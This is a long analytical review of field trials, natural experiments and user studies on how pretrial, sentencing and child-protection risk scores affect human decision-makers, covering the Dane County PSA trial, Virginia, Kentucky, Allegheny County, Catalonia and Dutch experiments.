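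A clear result does not guarantee a decision, either. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* repeats the findings and describes them as a contribution to continuing discussions, but announces no change in how the county uses the PSA. By then the council had been inactive for more than a year because it lacked staff.

### Why outcomes stayed the same

Danser and colleagues offer two best guesses about why defendants behaved no differently. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. Among defendants who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, those with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores.

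That comparison leaves out the people who stayed in jail throughout. Suppose commissioners used what they heard at the hearing to identify the least reliable high scorers, and set bail that those people could not pay. The high scorers who were released would then be safer than their scores suggested, and the scores would look less informative than they were. Closer supervision of high scorers would have the same effect.

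The other explanation is that bail had little influence on behaviour. The evaluators estimated that about 5% of arrested people would miss court or commit a crime if released on a signature bond but not if given, for example, low cash bail. The other 95% would have behaved the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

If that estimate is right, the PSA could hardly have changed the crime rate. Among people with a score of 5, the PSA moved 13 in every 100 from signature bonds to cash bail. If bail would deter 5% of those 13, the extra bail would stop 0.65 in every 100 people from offending, an effect too small for the trial to detect. This assumes that the people whose bail decisions changed were as likely to be deterred as everyone else, but even if they were twice as likely, the effect would be only 1.3 in every 100.

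It also follows that a much more accurate score would have made little difference to crime in Dane County, because the decision it informed affected crime so little. This is the trial's best evidence for the argument that only field trials can show what an aid achieves. Green and Chen's experiments paid workers more when their predictions were closer to the truth, so a better prediction counted as a benefit by design. No version of that task could have shown that better predictions might be of little use to the court.

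Neither explanation accounts for the lack of change in days spent in jail, which depend directly on bail. The final report doesn't explain this, but two things probably contributed. Commissioners became more lenient with some low scorers and stricter with high scorers, so the effects would partly cancel out. Many people can also pay bail of $500 or less and go home.

### Counting errors that nobody can see

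Rates of crime and detention don't show whether commissioners made better decisions. Researchers would like to measure that by how often decisions were wrong, but this brings back the problem of selective labels.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published in *PNAS* in 2025, solves part of the problem. In the paper, whether a decision is correct depends on what the person would do if released on a signature bond ("released" below). A commissioner can then make two kinds of error: a false negative, which is releasing someone who is then arrested again, and a false positive, which is imposing cash bail on someone who would not have been arrested again if released. Courts can count their false negatives, but they never learn which of their cash bail decisions were false positives.

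The solution starts from the people who would stay out of trouble if released. Call their share of all defendants S. Some of them are released, and the court sees that they stay out of trouble. The rest get cash bail, and these are the false positives. So in each group:

false positives = S − released and not rearrested

Nobody knows S. But because the case number decides who gets the score, S is the same on average in the group with the advice and the group without it. When researchers subtract one group's false positives from the other's, S drops out:

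change in false positives = −(change in released and not rearrested)

Everything on the right-hand side is in the court's records. (The line in the paper that states this step lacks the minus sign, but the theorem that follows has it.) The change in false negatives can be read directly from the records, so the total change in error is:

change in error = change in released and rearrested − L × change in released and not rearrested

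L is how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. If the two errors are equally bad, L is 1 and the formula gives the change in the misclassification rate, the share of all decisions that are wrong.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a court gives its judges advice in half of its cases, and suppose that releasing someone who would be rearrested is as bad as detaining someone who would not. With advice, 20% of all defendants are released and rearrested, and 50% are released and not rearrested. Without advice, the figures are 19% and 53%.

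False negatives are 1 point higher with advice. The share released and not rearrested is 3 points lower, so 3 more people in every 100 got cash bail although they would not have been rearrested if released. Advice therefore raises misclassification by 1 + 3 = 4 points.

The error rates themselves remain unknown. They depend on S, and the table works them out for two values that both fit the data:

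| | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released and rearrested | 20% | 19% |
| Released and not rearrested | 50% | 53% |
| Given cash bail | 30% | 28% |
| Wrong decisions if S is 60% | 20 + 10 = 30% | 19 + 7 = 26% |
| Wrong decisions if S is 75% | 20 + 25 = 45% | 19 + 22 = 41% |

The records are consistent with any value of S from 53%, the share known to have stayed out of trouble without advice, to 80%, since at least 20% are known to have been rearrested with advice. Judges without advice are wrong about a quarter of the time if S is 60%, and about two-fifths of the time if it is 75%. With advice, the misclassification rate could be anywhere from 23% to 50%. But the gap between the two groups' misclassification rates is 4 points for every value of S.

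In this example advice makes both errors more common, so it does harm whatever the value of L. Often one error will rise as the other falls. If advice had cut the share released and rearrested from 19% to 17%, with the other figures unchanged, the change in error would be −2 + 3L. Only someone who thinks a needless order of cash bail is less than two-thirds as bad as releasing a person who reoffends would then want the advice. The county has to choose L itself, because the trial can measure only how often each error occurs.

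### What the PSA did to errors

In the interim data from Dane County, the researchers found no significant effect of the PSA on false negatives, false positives or misclassification, overall or by race and gender. They also found no clear sign that, in cases where the PSA recommended cash bail, having it made commissioners better at choosing when to override it.

Counts that Imai and colleagues published from a slightly earlier version of the data give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Without the PSA, 22.4% of defendants were released and rearrested, and 52.4% were released and not rearrested. With the PSA, the figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. By the formula, misclassification fell by 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The 2025 analysis also adjusts for defendants' characteristics, which can narrow that margin. Even so, data like these can rule out a very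 large improvement but not a modest one. The researchers call the results an illustration of the method, not the trial's final analysis.

### What the method assumes

The derivation rests on three assumptions. First, assignment is random, or as good as random once researchers account for recorded facts about the case. Second, every kind of case has some chance of getting the advice and some chance of not getting it. The odd-even rule satisfies these two.

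The third assumption is that the advice affects what defendants do only through the judge's decision. Under this assumption, a person released on a signature bond would behave the same way whether or not the judge saw a score. Researchers call this a single-blind design because the assumption holds most clearly when defendants don't know which group they are in. The analysis also assumes that the advice in one case does not affect decisions in another, so it includes only first arrests.

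The method does not require researchers to know everything the judge knew, which is a major advantage over the earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues. They wanted to estimate the PSA's effect separately for people who would reoffend whatever the judge decided, people who would not reoffend in any case, and people who would reoffend only if released. To do so, they had to assume that their data included everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. They doubted this assumption because defence lawyers sometimes mentioned a job or a family that the data did not record, so they had to test how far their results depended on it.

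According to the paper, the trial's design guarantees all the assumptions, but the single-blind assumption is doubtful in Dane County. Greiner and colleagues describe commissioners mentioning the score aloud in front of the defendant, and assessors bringing it up when the commissioners forgot. Hearing that they are high risk might not change how defendants behave. Supervision is a more serious problem. Commissioners decided whether to refer a released person to the county's Pretrial Services office but rarely said how closely to supervise them. The office then used the level printed with the PSA in even-numbered cases and made its own judgement in odd-numbered ones. Two people with identical bonds could therefore get different supervision depending on their case numbers.

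If supervision affects behaviour, S is no longer the same in both groups. The formula would understate the change in false positives by 1 percentage point, a quarter of the total effect in the invented example, if the supervision levels recommended with the PSA kept an extra 1% of all defendants out of trouble. There is no evidence that the error was this large, and the lack of any overall effect on crime suggests that supervision had little effect. The Utah trial avoids the problem of defendants hearing the score. *Triage Score* points out that they had no way of knowing what the judge had looked at, because there was no live hearing.

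The method's definition of an error is also open to question, because it considers only what a person would do if released. It treats cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would reoffend after release, even if they would also reoffend after paying bail. The final report estimates that bail makes no difference to about 95% of arrested people. So for many of the people who would reoffend, a "correct" order of cash bail prevents nothing and may keep them in jail.

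*Triage Score* responds to this by also considering what each person would do if given cash bail. The method can then treat people whom bail would stop from offending differently from those who would offend anyway, or whom bail would make more likely to offend. This requires a stronger assumption, that the researchers have seen everything that influenced the judge. The assumption is plausible in Utah because they obtained the same files the judges used. Whether judges there did better with the PSA depended on how much weight the researchers gave to avoiding crime, cash bail and needless bail. The more weight they gave to avoiding cash bail itself, the more often decisions made with the PSA were better, because judges without it were harsher.

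### The algorithm on its own

Whether the court should simply follow the algorithm is harder to judge, because the trial has no group of cases in which the PSA's recommendation took effect automatically. The recommendation is on record for every case, but its result can be seen only when the commissioner released the person.

In the group without the printout, the PSA and the commissioner disagreed in about 30% of cases. In 20.7% of all cases, the PSA recommended cash bail and the commissioner ordered a signature bond. The outcome is known for these people, so researchers can tell who was right. The preprint *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports that in another 9.4%, the PSA recommended a signature bond and the commissioner ordered cash bail. Nobody knows how many of these people would have reoffended if released, so the PSA could have been wrong about all of them or none of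 them.

The difference between the two misclassification rates could therefore be 9.4 points higher or lower depending on facts that nobody observed, a range of almost 19 points. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's does not remove this uncertainty, because the same unseen outcomes are missing from both groups. The researchers can only calculate the lowest and highest values that fit the data. Randomisation lets them narrow the range. Commissioners who had the printout ordered cash bail against a recommendation of release in only 7.4% of cases, so more outcomes are visible in that group. Since the groups are alike on average, those outcomes also provide information about the other group, and the range shrinks to about 15 points. Facts about individual cases can narrow it further.

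Even a wide range can settle some questions, such as whether the PSA or the commissioner would produce more false positives (needless cash bail) in the cases where they disagreed. Commissioners released 20.7% of defendants against the PSA's recommendation. If about 70% of them stayed out of trouble, as did everyone released without the PSA, following the PSA would have meant needless cash bail for about 14.5% of all defendants. Commissioners' needless orders of cash bail against a recommendation of release can't exceed 9.4%. On that assumption, the PSA alone would have produced at least 5 percentage points more false positives, whatever the missing outcomes were.

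The published analysis, which uses the actual outcomes for these people, reaches the same conclusion. The PSA alone would have ordered needless cash bail (a false positive) substantially more often than the commissioner did, and the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. The commissioner was clearly better if a false positive was at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. At lower ratios, including when the two errors were equally bad, the data did not show which was better overall. The PSA alone was never clearly better, even when a false positive was treated as only a hundredth as bad as a false negative. The abstract's statement that algorithms classify worse than the judge therefore rests mainly on false positives.

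The researchers also asked when commissioners should see the PSA. The best rule they found was to provide it only for people with a violence flag and fairly high scores for both missed hearings and new crime. This rule cut misclassification by just one point compared with never providing the PSA.

The same method works for any algorithm that can make a recommendation in every case, including one that did not exist during the trial. To demonstrate this, the researchers gave the language model Llama 3 the facts that go into the PSA for each person and had it choose between cash bail and release. It too would have ordered needless cash bail much more often than the commissioner, in every group they examined, with no general difference in false negatives. This is weak evidence of what a language model could do now, because Llama 3 dates from 2024, is far weaker than current models, and had neither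 the police affidavit nor the lawyers' arguments. But the researchers have published their data, so anyone can run a newer model on the same 1,891 cases and calculate the range again without another trial.

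## The case for experiments on professionals and natural experiments in official records

Field trials such as the one in Dane County take years, while crowdworker studies take days but mostly recruit people who have never set bail. Researchers can instead give invented or past cases to judges, doctors or caseworkers, which keeps the control of an online study. They can also search the records of real decisions for a natural experiment, in which an accident or a rule gave some cases the aid, or a different version of it, for reasons unrelated to the cases themselves.

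### Professionals judging constructed cases

In a vignette experiment, judges do a simplified version of their job. Researchers can decide at random who sees the score, and they can change one fact about the defendant while keeping the rest the same. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) ran such an experiment with practising judges. According to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), risk assessment widened the gap between the sentences of poorer and better-off defendants in that experiment, possibly by triggering negative stereotypes about poor people. That effect would be hard to isolate in court records, because poor defendants may also differ in their charges, criminal histories and lawyers.

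Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. An algorithm's predictions made correct decisions more likely on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Green and Chen's crowdworkers saw the five facts that the model used, plus race and gender, so they had very little to add to its score. Their failure to beat it may reflect the limited information they had more than the abilities of people in general.

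Experiments on professionals still lack real consequences, including consequences for the professionals themselves. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who commits a new crime has larger consequences for them than jailing someone who would not have committed one, a pressure that a vignette leaves out. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) makes a similar point about child-protection staff, who may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of abuse. Experiments on radiologists are probably closer to real work, since reading a scan is much the same task in both settings, but a missed diagnosis in the experiment harms no one.

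One way to check how much this matters is to link professionals' answers to their real cases. *Prediction Errors, Incarceration, and Violent Crime* asked prosecutors how rates of violent rearrest vary with age and criminal history. The prosecutors underestimated how much rearrest falls with age and overestimated how much it rises with a longer record. The study then matched these beliefs to the cases each prosecutor had handled, which the office had assigned more or less at random, and found that the beliefs predicted incarceration. The study involved no decision aid, but the same approach could show whether a judge who follows a score in vignettes also follows it in court.

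### One point either side of a cutoff

Virginia's courts began using a risk score statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences. Eligible people had no violent convictions and faced jail or prison under the state's sentencing guidelines. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for facts such as age, employment and past convictions. The cutoff was chosen to pick out the quarter at lowest risk. If a person's total fell below it, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment.

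Stevenson and Doleac compared people who scored just below the cutoff with people who scored just above it. People whose scores are a point or two apart differ little, but that gap can decide whether the box is ticked. In this method, called regression discontinuity, researchers fit one line to the sentences below the cutoff and another to those above it, and take the jump between the lines as the effect of the recommendation. People just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The increase in sentence length looks smaller when measured in months. In their *Online Appendix* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac put it at 1.75 months (standard error 0.8), or 16% of the average sentence of 10.7 months.

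The comparison works only if nobody manipulates scores to move defendants across the cutoff. A prosecutor who wanted a defendant in prison could find a reason to add a point, and the group above the cutoff would then include the defendants prosecutors most wanted to imprison. Stevenson and Doleac found no jump at the cutoff in age, sex, race, offence, recent convictions or guideline sentence. They also saw no obvious bunching of scores on one side, but that check is weak because many totals are multiples of three, so the distribution would be uneven even without manipulation.

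Missing scores are a bigger worry. Officials scored only about 70% of the people who appeared eligible, and state sentencing staff said they skipped the form more often when the prosecutor had already negotiated a fixed sentence. If they skipped it before knowing the score, the comparison is sound but applies only to the people they scored. If some of them worked out the score and then left out a form with an inconvenient result, the two sides of the cutoff could differ in ways the records don't show.

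A jump at the cutoff also can't show what the score did to sentencing as a whole. For that, Stevenson and Doleac used difference-in-differences. They measured how outcomes changed for eligible people after July 2002, and subtracted the change over the same period for people convicted of other felonies or otherwise ineligible. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general move towards harsher sentencing, drops out. (In a Texas county, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants booked just before and just after a new score policy, a design that depends on nothing else changing at that moment.)

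The appendix estimates, based on about 64,600 cases, show increases of 1.0 percentage point in incarceration and 0.8 points in new felony convictions within three years. Both increases could be due to chance. The 2019 paper had reported a small but statistically significant rise in reoffending. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude only that the score did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

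Difference-in-differences requires that no other change in July 2002 affected only the eligible cases. Virginia is a good place to check this because its sentencing commission records every change to the guidelines. Stevenson and Doleac found only trivial changes, and the mix of eligible cases did not shift relative to that of ineligible cases.

So judges responded to the score, but the totals hardly changed. One reason is that judges also responded when there was no tick. The 2019 paper estimates that sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Another reason is that judges followed the recommendation for an alternative punishment in only 44% of the cases that had one.

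Judges also departed from the risk score when sentencing young defendants. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult added nine. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and young defendants got sentences about 23% shorter than older ones with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would count this leniency as a prediction error, though the judges may have known the risk.

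An online study could have found the jump at the cutoff and perhaps the leniency towards young defendants, but not that prosecutors and judges together left the incarceration rate unchanged, that reoffending did not fall, or that use declined over the following years, as Stevenson and Doleac found. Surveys give a hint of the reasons. In *Judging Risk*, a survey that Garrett and Monahan first circulated in 2018, one judge added "I also don't go to psychics" after admitting to paying very little attention to risk worksheets at sentencing.

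### Adding a recommendation to an existing score

Virginia introduced its score and its recommendation together, so nobody can tell which one changed judges' sentences. Kentucky introduced its score first and its recommendation later, which allows Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to study the effect of a recommendation when judges already had access to the score.

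Within a day of an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer had a risk score from 0 to 24 but told the judge only the level: low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). In June 2011, a state law began recommending release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for high-risk cases. The score was calculated the same way as before.

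Albright first ran a difference-in-differences comparison on about 131,000 cases, with high-risk defendants as the control group. The rate of lenient bail for other defendants rose by 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%, an increase of about half.

Albright next looked at cases near the line between 13 and 14 points. People on either side of it were almost equally risky, but after June 2011 only those with 13 or fewer got the recommendation. Simply comparing the two groups after that date would still be misleading, because judges were also told that people with 13 points were "moderate" risk and people with 14 were "high", and because people with 14 points more often had an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law too, so Albright measured the gap in how often the two groups got lenient bail before and after the law, and took the growth in that gap as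 the effect of the recommendation.

| Line between levels | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges gave lenient bail to only 16% of people just over the high-risk line, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

The law also made it compulsory to mention the risk level on the call, which had previously been optional. Some of the growth in the gap at the high-risk line could therefore come from judges hearing "moderate" or "high" for the first time. The line between low and moderate can be used to estimate how much. The recommendation was the same on both sides of that line, so if the gap there grew, it was presumably because more judges heard the level. The gap there before the law was 80% of the gap afterward (7.9 ÷ 9.9),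 which suggests that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases.

Albright then worked out the worst case. Suppose the whole 6.5-point gap before the law came from the words "moderate" and "high", which were heard in 80% of cases. If they were heard in every case, the gap would be 6.5 ÷ 0.8 = 8.1 points, 1.6 points more. Subtracting 1.6 from 6.2 leaves 4.6 points for the recommendation. The effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30 to 40% of the starting rate.

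That range is too narrow for the evidence because it treats the 80% figure as certain. The figure depends on an increase of 2.0 points that could easily be due to chance, and on less than three months of data from before the law. If judges had used the level in only half of cases, the same arithmetic would give 6.2 − 6.5, and the lower end would be zero.

Albright ran a simpler and more convincing check on people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, about 7% of cases. A judge on the phone already knows that such a person is low risk, so hearing the word "low" adds no information. Their rate of lenient bail, initially 66%, still rose by about 15 percentage points relative to that of high-risk defendants.

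The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would have changed who came before the judges, so Albright left those offences out. But she could not separate the effect of the recommendation itself from the effect of its coming from the state legislature. Kentucky's judges also had to give a reason for going against it, though a couple of words would do. A recommendation printed under a vendor's score might have less effect.

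### Cover for a decision that goes wrong

Albright argues that if the recommendations only gave judges information, they should have had almost no effect in Kentucky, because most judges already knew the risk level. She attributes the effect to judges' reduced liability for mistakes, meaning damage to their reputations more than legal penalties.

A release that goes wrong is visible in a way that a needless detention is not. In Albright's model a judge sets money bail when

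chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance of detention × cost of detaining

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and the judge gives the resulting blame a weight of 10. The left side is 2. Suppose also that money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, and the judge gives that outcome a weight of 3. The right side is 1.5, so the judge sets bail. Now suppose the state recommends release. If the defendant commits misconduct, the judge can point to the recommendation, so the weight of the blame falls to 6. The left side drops to 1.2 and the judge releases the defendant, although the estimated risk is still 20%.

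Evidence from Virginia offers some support. The state had a separate risk tool for sex offenders, which could only raise the recommended maximum sentence. Stevenson and Doleac found that after courts adopted it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24%. They favor the explanation that a low score protected judges from political blame, and several judges suggested this in interviews. But sex offenders made up only 3% of the cases, and neither they nor Albright measured blame.

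Other explanations fit the Kentucky results too. Judges may have felt they should do what the legislature asked, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. They may also have favoured whichever option someone named first. Albright claims only that her results are consistent with the liability theory, which is about as strong a claim as they support.

If Albright is right about the cause, an online study could not have produced this effect, because crowdworkers have no reputation at stake and can't be publicly blamed for a defendant's release. An online study could still help test her explanation. If recommendations influenced crowdworkers as much as they influenced Kentucky's judges, blame would not be needed to explain the result.

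### Real calls with the wrong score

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20 for each call, calculated from county records about everyone connected with it. If the part of the score that predicts a child's removal from home reaches 18, the screen marks the case as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

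For some time after the launch, a technical fault fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the recorded values. As a result, workers saw scores on real cases that were usually slightly wrong but sometimes very wrong. No ethics board would let researchers show workers wrong scores on real cases deliberately. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers saw and did, using data on 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

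Workers' decisions depended on more than the displayed score. If they had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated calls with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the correct score was. Among calls that showed a score of 11 to 15, however, they investigated almost 60% of those where the correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They also investigated 66% of all the calls marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have been marked.

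De-Arteaga and colleagues read this as evidence that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the gap between 66% and 57% shows only that workers used other information, not that they noticed anything wrong with the score. A family whose correct score is lower probably also sounds less alarming on the phone, so even workers with no score would have investigated fewer such calls.

The workers' decisions may also have influenced the correct scores. The researchers calculated these scores afterwards, and information about the adults in a case, such as who is thought to have harmed the child, can change in the meantime. An investigation could cause such a change, so some calls might have a higher recalculated score because workers investigated them. That would make the workers look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than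 the fault did.

Among calls that should have been marked mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it, and the researchers credit the tool. Yet after the launch this share was about the same whatever score the faulty tool displayed, even when the score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score caused the increase, the share should not have risen for calls with a wrongly low score. The tool's arrival may have made workers check the records more carefully on every call, or something else may have changed that August, though the researchers say there was no apparent change in policy or in the types of call.

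The direction of an error seems to matter as well. Allegheny's workers compensated for scores that were too low much more than for scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

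An online experiment that inserted wrong scores at random would remove most of these doubts, but its participants could not do what the Allegheny staff did, because the staff had the caller's account, hundreds of items of correct data in another window and, in many cases, years of practice at screening calls without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that this experience was important. They ask whether workers hired after the launch would do as well, but nobody can answer that from their data.

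### Judges who override

None of these designs shows whether overrides improve decisions. To find out, Angelova and colleagues used the way a large mid-Atlantic city assigns judges to bail cases. About 60 judges cover the court in rotating shifts, day and night, so the judge a defendant gets depends mostly on the time of the arrest. In 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020, judges overrode the algorithm 18% of the time, and in 54% of those where it recommended detention.

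A judge might override the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people than its designers did. The researchers didn't want to count this difference in values as a mistake, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compared her decisions with releasing the 80% who have the lowest scores. The better decision-maker is the one whose released defendants miss court or get arrested again less often.

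Some of those low scorers were in jail and had no chance to misbehave, which is the selective labels problem. The rotating shifts help because they give the judges similar defendants on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one judge releases 70% of defendants and 11% of those released break the terms, another releases 80% with 12%, and a third releases 90% with 13%. The researchers can draw a line through these points and extend it to 100%, which gives an estimate of 14% if the court released everyone. Doing the same with only the defendants below a given score estimates the algorithm's result at that cutoff.

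By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average they raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% did better. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 reports the same shares.

The method works only if the judges' cases are comparable, and the recorded characteristics of defendants were balanced across judges within each shift and period. The line must also be right beyond the most lenient judge. Angelova and colleagues tested this assumption by extending the line only as far as that judge and assuming the best or worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without the rotating shifts, the share of judges who did worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumed the best or worst about the jailed defendants.

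The paper's more surprising claim, that most judges override no better than chance, is much less certain. The estimate is 69% of judges, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. It depends on the finding that 14.7% of defendants would break the terms of release if the court released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those whom judges did release. The 14.7% figure has a standard error of one percentage point, so the two rates may not differ.

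Third, the method requires that judges are trying to do what the researchers measure. The law in this city tells judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new crimes, and the results were similar when the researchers weighted crimes by their cost to society. In Virginia, the same method would have given judges worse ratings for being lenient with young defendants. The fixed release rate may also partly explain why these judges look so much worse than the Dane County commissioners, whose risk score would have put more people on cash bail if the court had simply followed it.

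What separated the better judges from the rest was how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. Both groups overrode about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts in the score. But after a different defendant, out on bail, was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges released 5.6 points fewer of the unrelated people who came before them over the next few shifts, while the better judges barely changed. (The "better" group is a generous one: it includes any judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%.)

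Green and Chen's crowdworkers also did worse than the score they were shown, so the average result could be found without court records. Only court records could reveal the exceptions, because a crowdworker who sees seven facts on a screen has no extra information to use well or badly, and can't be frightened by news about a defendant a colleague released.

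## Whether crowdworkers and professionals respond to advice alike

Judges differ from crowdworkers in their training, in what they know about a defendant, and in how a mistake would affect them. To find out how much the difference between the people matters, researchers have to give both groups the same cases and the same advice, and few have done so. Raees and Papangelis found that in about half of the studies they reviewed, researchers acknowledged the limits of recruiting laypeople.

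Direct comparisons only partly support the usual expectation that novices rely on advice and experts dismiss it. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) summarizes earlier research as showing this pattern, and adds that experts may do worse as a result.

### Recidivism predictions in Catalonia

Catalonia's prison service has used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2010. Staff fill in 43 items about a prisoner, and a formula turns them into risk scores. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) built a statistical model from the 23 items that RisCanvi uses to predict violent reoffending. Participants read those items for 11 released prisoners and estimated each one's risk of returning to prison for a new crime within two years. Most of them then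 saw the model's estimate and could change their own.

The participants included 541 Prolific workers living in Catalonia, across three rounds, and 68 people chosen for their background. The first 54 of those 68 were 25 data scientists and 29 "domain experts" (25 professionals recruited through the Justice Department and four criminology students). Another 14 professionals took part later.

Domain experts changed their estimate in 37% of cases after seeing the model's, crowdworkers in 26% and data scientists in 13%. So the people who knew the field revised more often than laypeople, the opposite of the usual expectation. Combining the domain experts and data scientists would have hidden this, because their rates average out at 26%, the same as the crowdworkers'. (Portela and colleagues also give an overall rate of 20%, which doesn't fit the other three, since nearly nine in ten participants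 were crowdworkers.)

A higher revision rate may not mean a greater willingness to take advice, because someone whose first estimate already matches the model's has nothing to revise. The domain experts and data scientists generally started further from the model than the crowdworkers did. Confidence doesn't explain the differences in revision rates. Domain experts and data scientists were both slightly less sure of their first estimates than crowdworkers (about 3.5 against 3.9 on a five-point scale), yet one of these two groups revised most and the other least.

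Familiarity with the tool may partly explain how professionals respond to advice. In later group discussions, some domain experts said they believed they had been using the same RisCanvi algorithm they use in their jobs, although the instructions said otherwise.

Portela and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a participant gave a higher risk to a random person who went back to prison than to a random person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and the model itself scored 0.75 on the cases used from the second round on. These are the average scores of participants who saw risk as a percentage:

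| Group | First estimate | After advice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, second round | 0.582 | 0.665 | 0.083 |
| Crowdworkers, third round | 0.590 | 0.669 | 0.079 |
| Data science students | 0.652 | 0.690 | 0.038 |
| Data science professionals | 0.736 | 0.729 | −0.007 |
| Justice Department professionals, first group | 0.636 | 0.773 | 0.137 |
| Justice Department professionals, later group | 0.549 | 0.701 | 0.152 |

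The Justice Department professionals gained most. Gains were much smaller among the other participants, who saw risk as a score out of 10. In that group, the professionals' gains (0.036 and 0.032) were again about twice the crowdworkers' (0.016 and 0.019).

These results rest on very little data. Only three of the 11 people in the cases went back to prison, which leaves 24 pairs for a participant to put in the right order. The first professionals gained more than the crowdworkers by only about one correct pair. The researchers calculated that they needed 88 people in each group to detect a medium-sized difference reliably. The first targeted group had 54 people, of whom 36 saw percentages and 18 saw scores. In the later group, six saw percentages and eight saw scores.

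The later group of professionals did worse than the earlier one. Their initial estimates were less accurate than those of any group of crowdworkers, and their revised estimates were much less accurate than the earlier group's. Portela and colleagues suggest that attention may have flagged in the last few cases, but call this an assumption. Still, the advice improved the later group's estimates about as much as the earlier group's, so the poor result casts more doubt on how well professionals predict than on how they respond to advice.

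Many of the differences that Portela and colleagues count as significant meet only the threshold of p < 0.1. One in ten comparisons between identical groups would meet that threshold by chance, and the researchers made a great many comparisons. A stronger result is that, among people who saw percentages, the first targeted group was more accurate than the crowdworkers after advice, with p around 0.01. But this group was already more accurate before it saw the advice, so the result doesn't show that it used the advice better than the crowdworkers did.

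The study also had no professionals who worked without the model, so their measured gains from its advice could be inflated, as the crowdworkers' were. In the second round, the 17 crowdworkers who never saw the model's estimate scored 0.652. Those who did see it scored only 0.582 on their first estimates, perhaps because they put less effort into an answer they expected to revise. The advice raised their accuracy by 0.083 from those first estimates, but their final accuracy was only 0.013 higher than that of the workers who never saw it.

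### Dutch citizens and civil servants

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) used much larger samples in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Their participants played members of a Dutch school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The instructions described the score as 95% accurate and attributed it at random to either an algorithm or a team of consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. Following the advice meant dismissing the teacher with the lowest score.

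Few people did. In the first experiment, in February 2020, 11.5% of the 605 citizens followed the algorithm and 11.9% followed the consultants. The second experiment, in March 2020, had 904 citizens and varied the name of the lowest-scoring teacher, which was either typically Dutch or typically Moroccan. A third repeated this with 1,345 civil servants in February 2021. To test the effect of the name, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used only participants of Dutch descent:

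| Share who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher | Moroccan name | Dutch name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, either kind of advice | 12.3% | 8.6% |
| Civil servants, either kind of advice | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| Citizens, algorithm's advice only | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's advice only | 2.7% | 5.9% |

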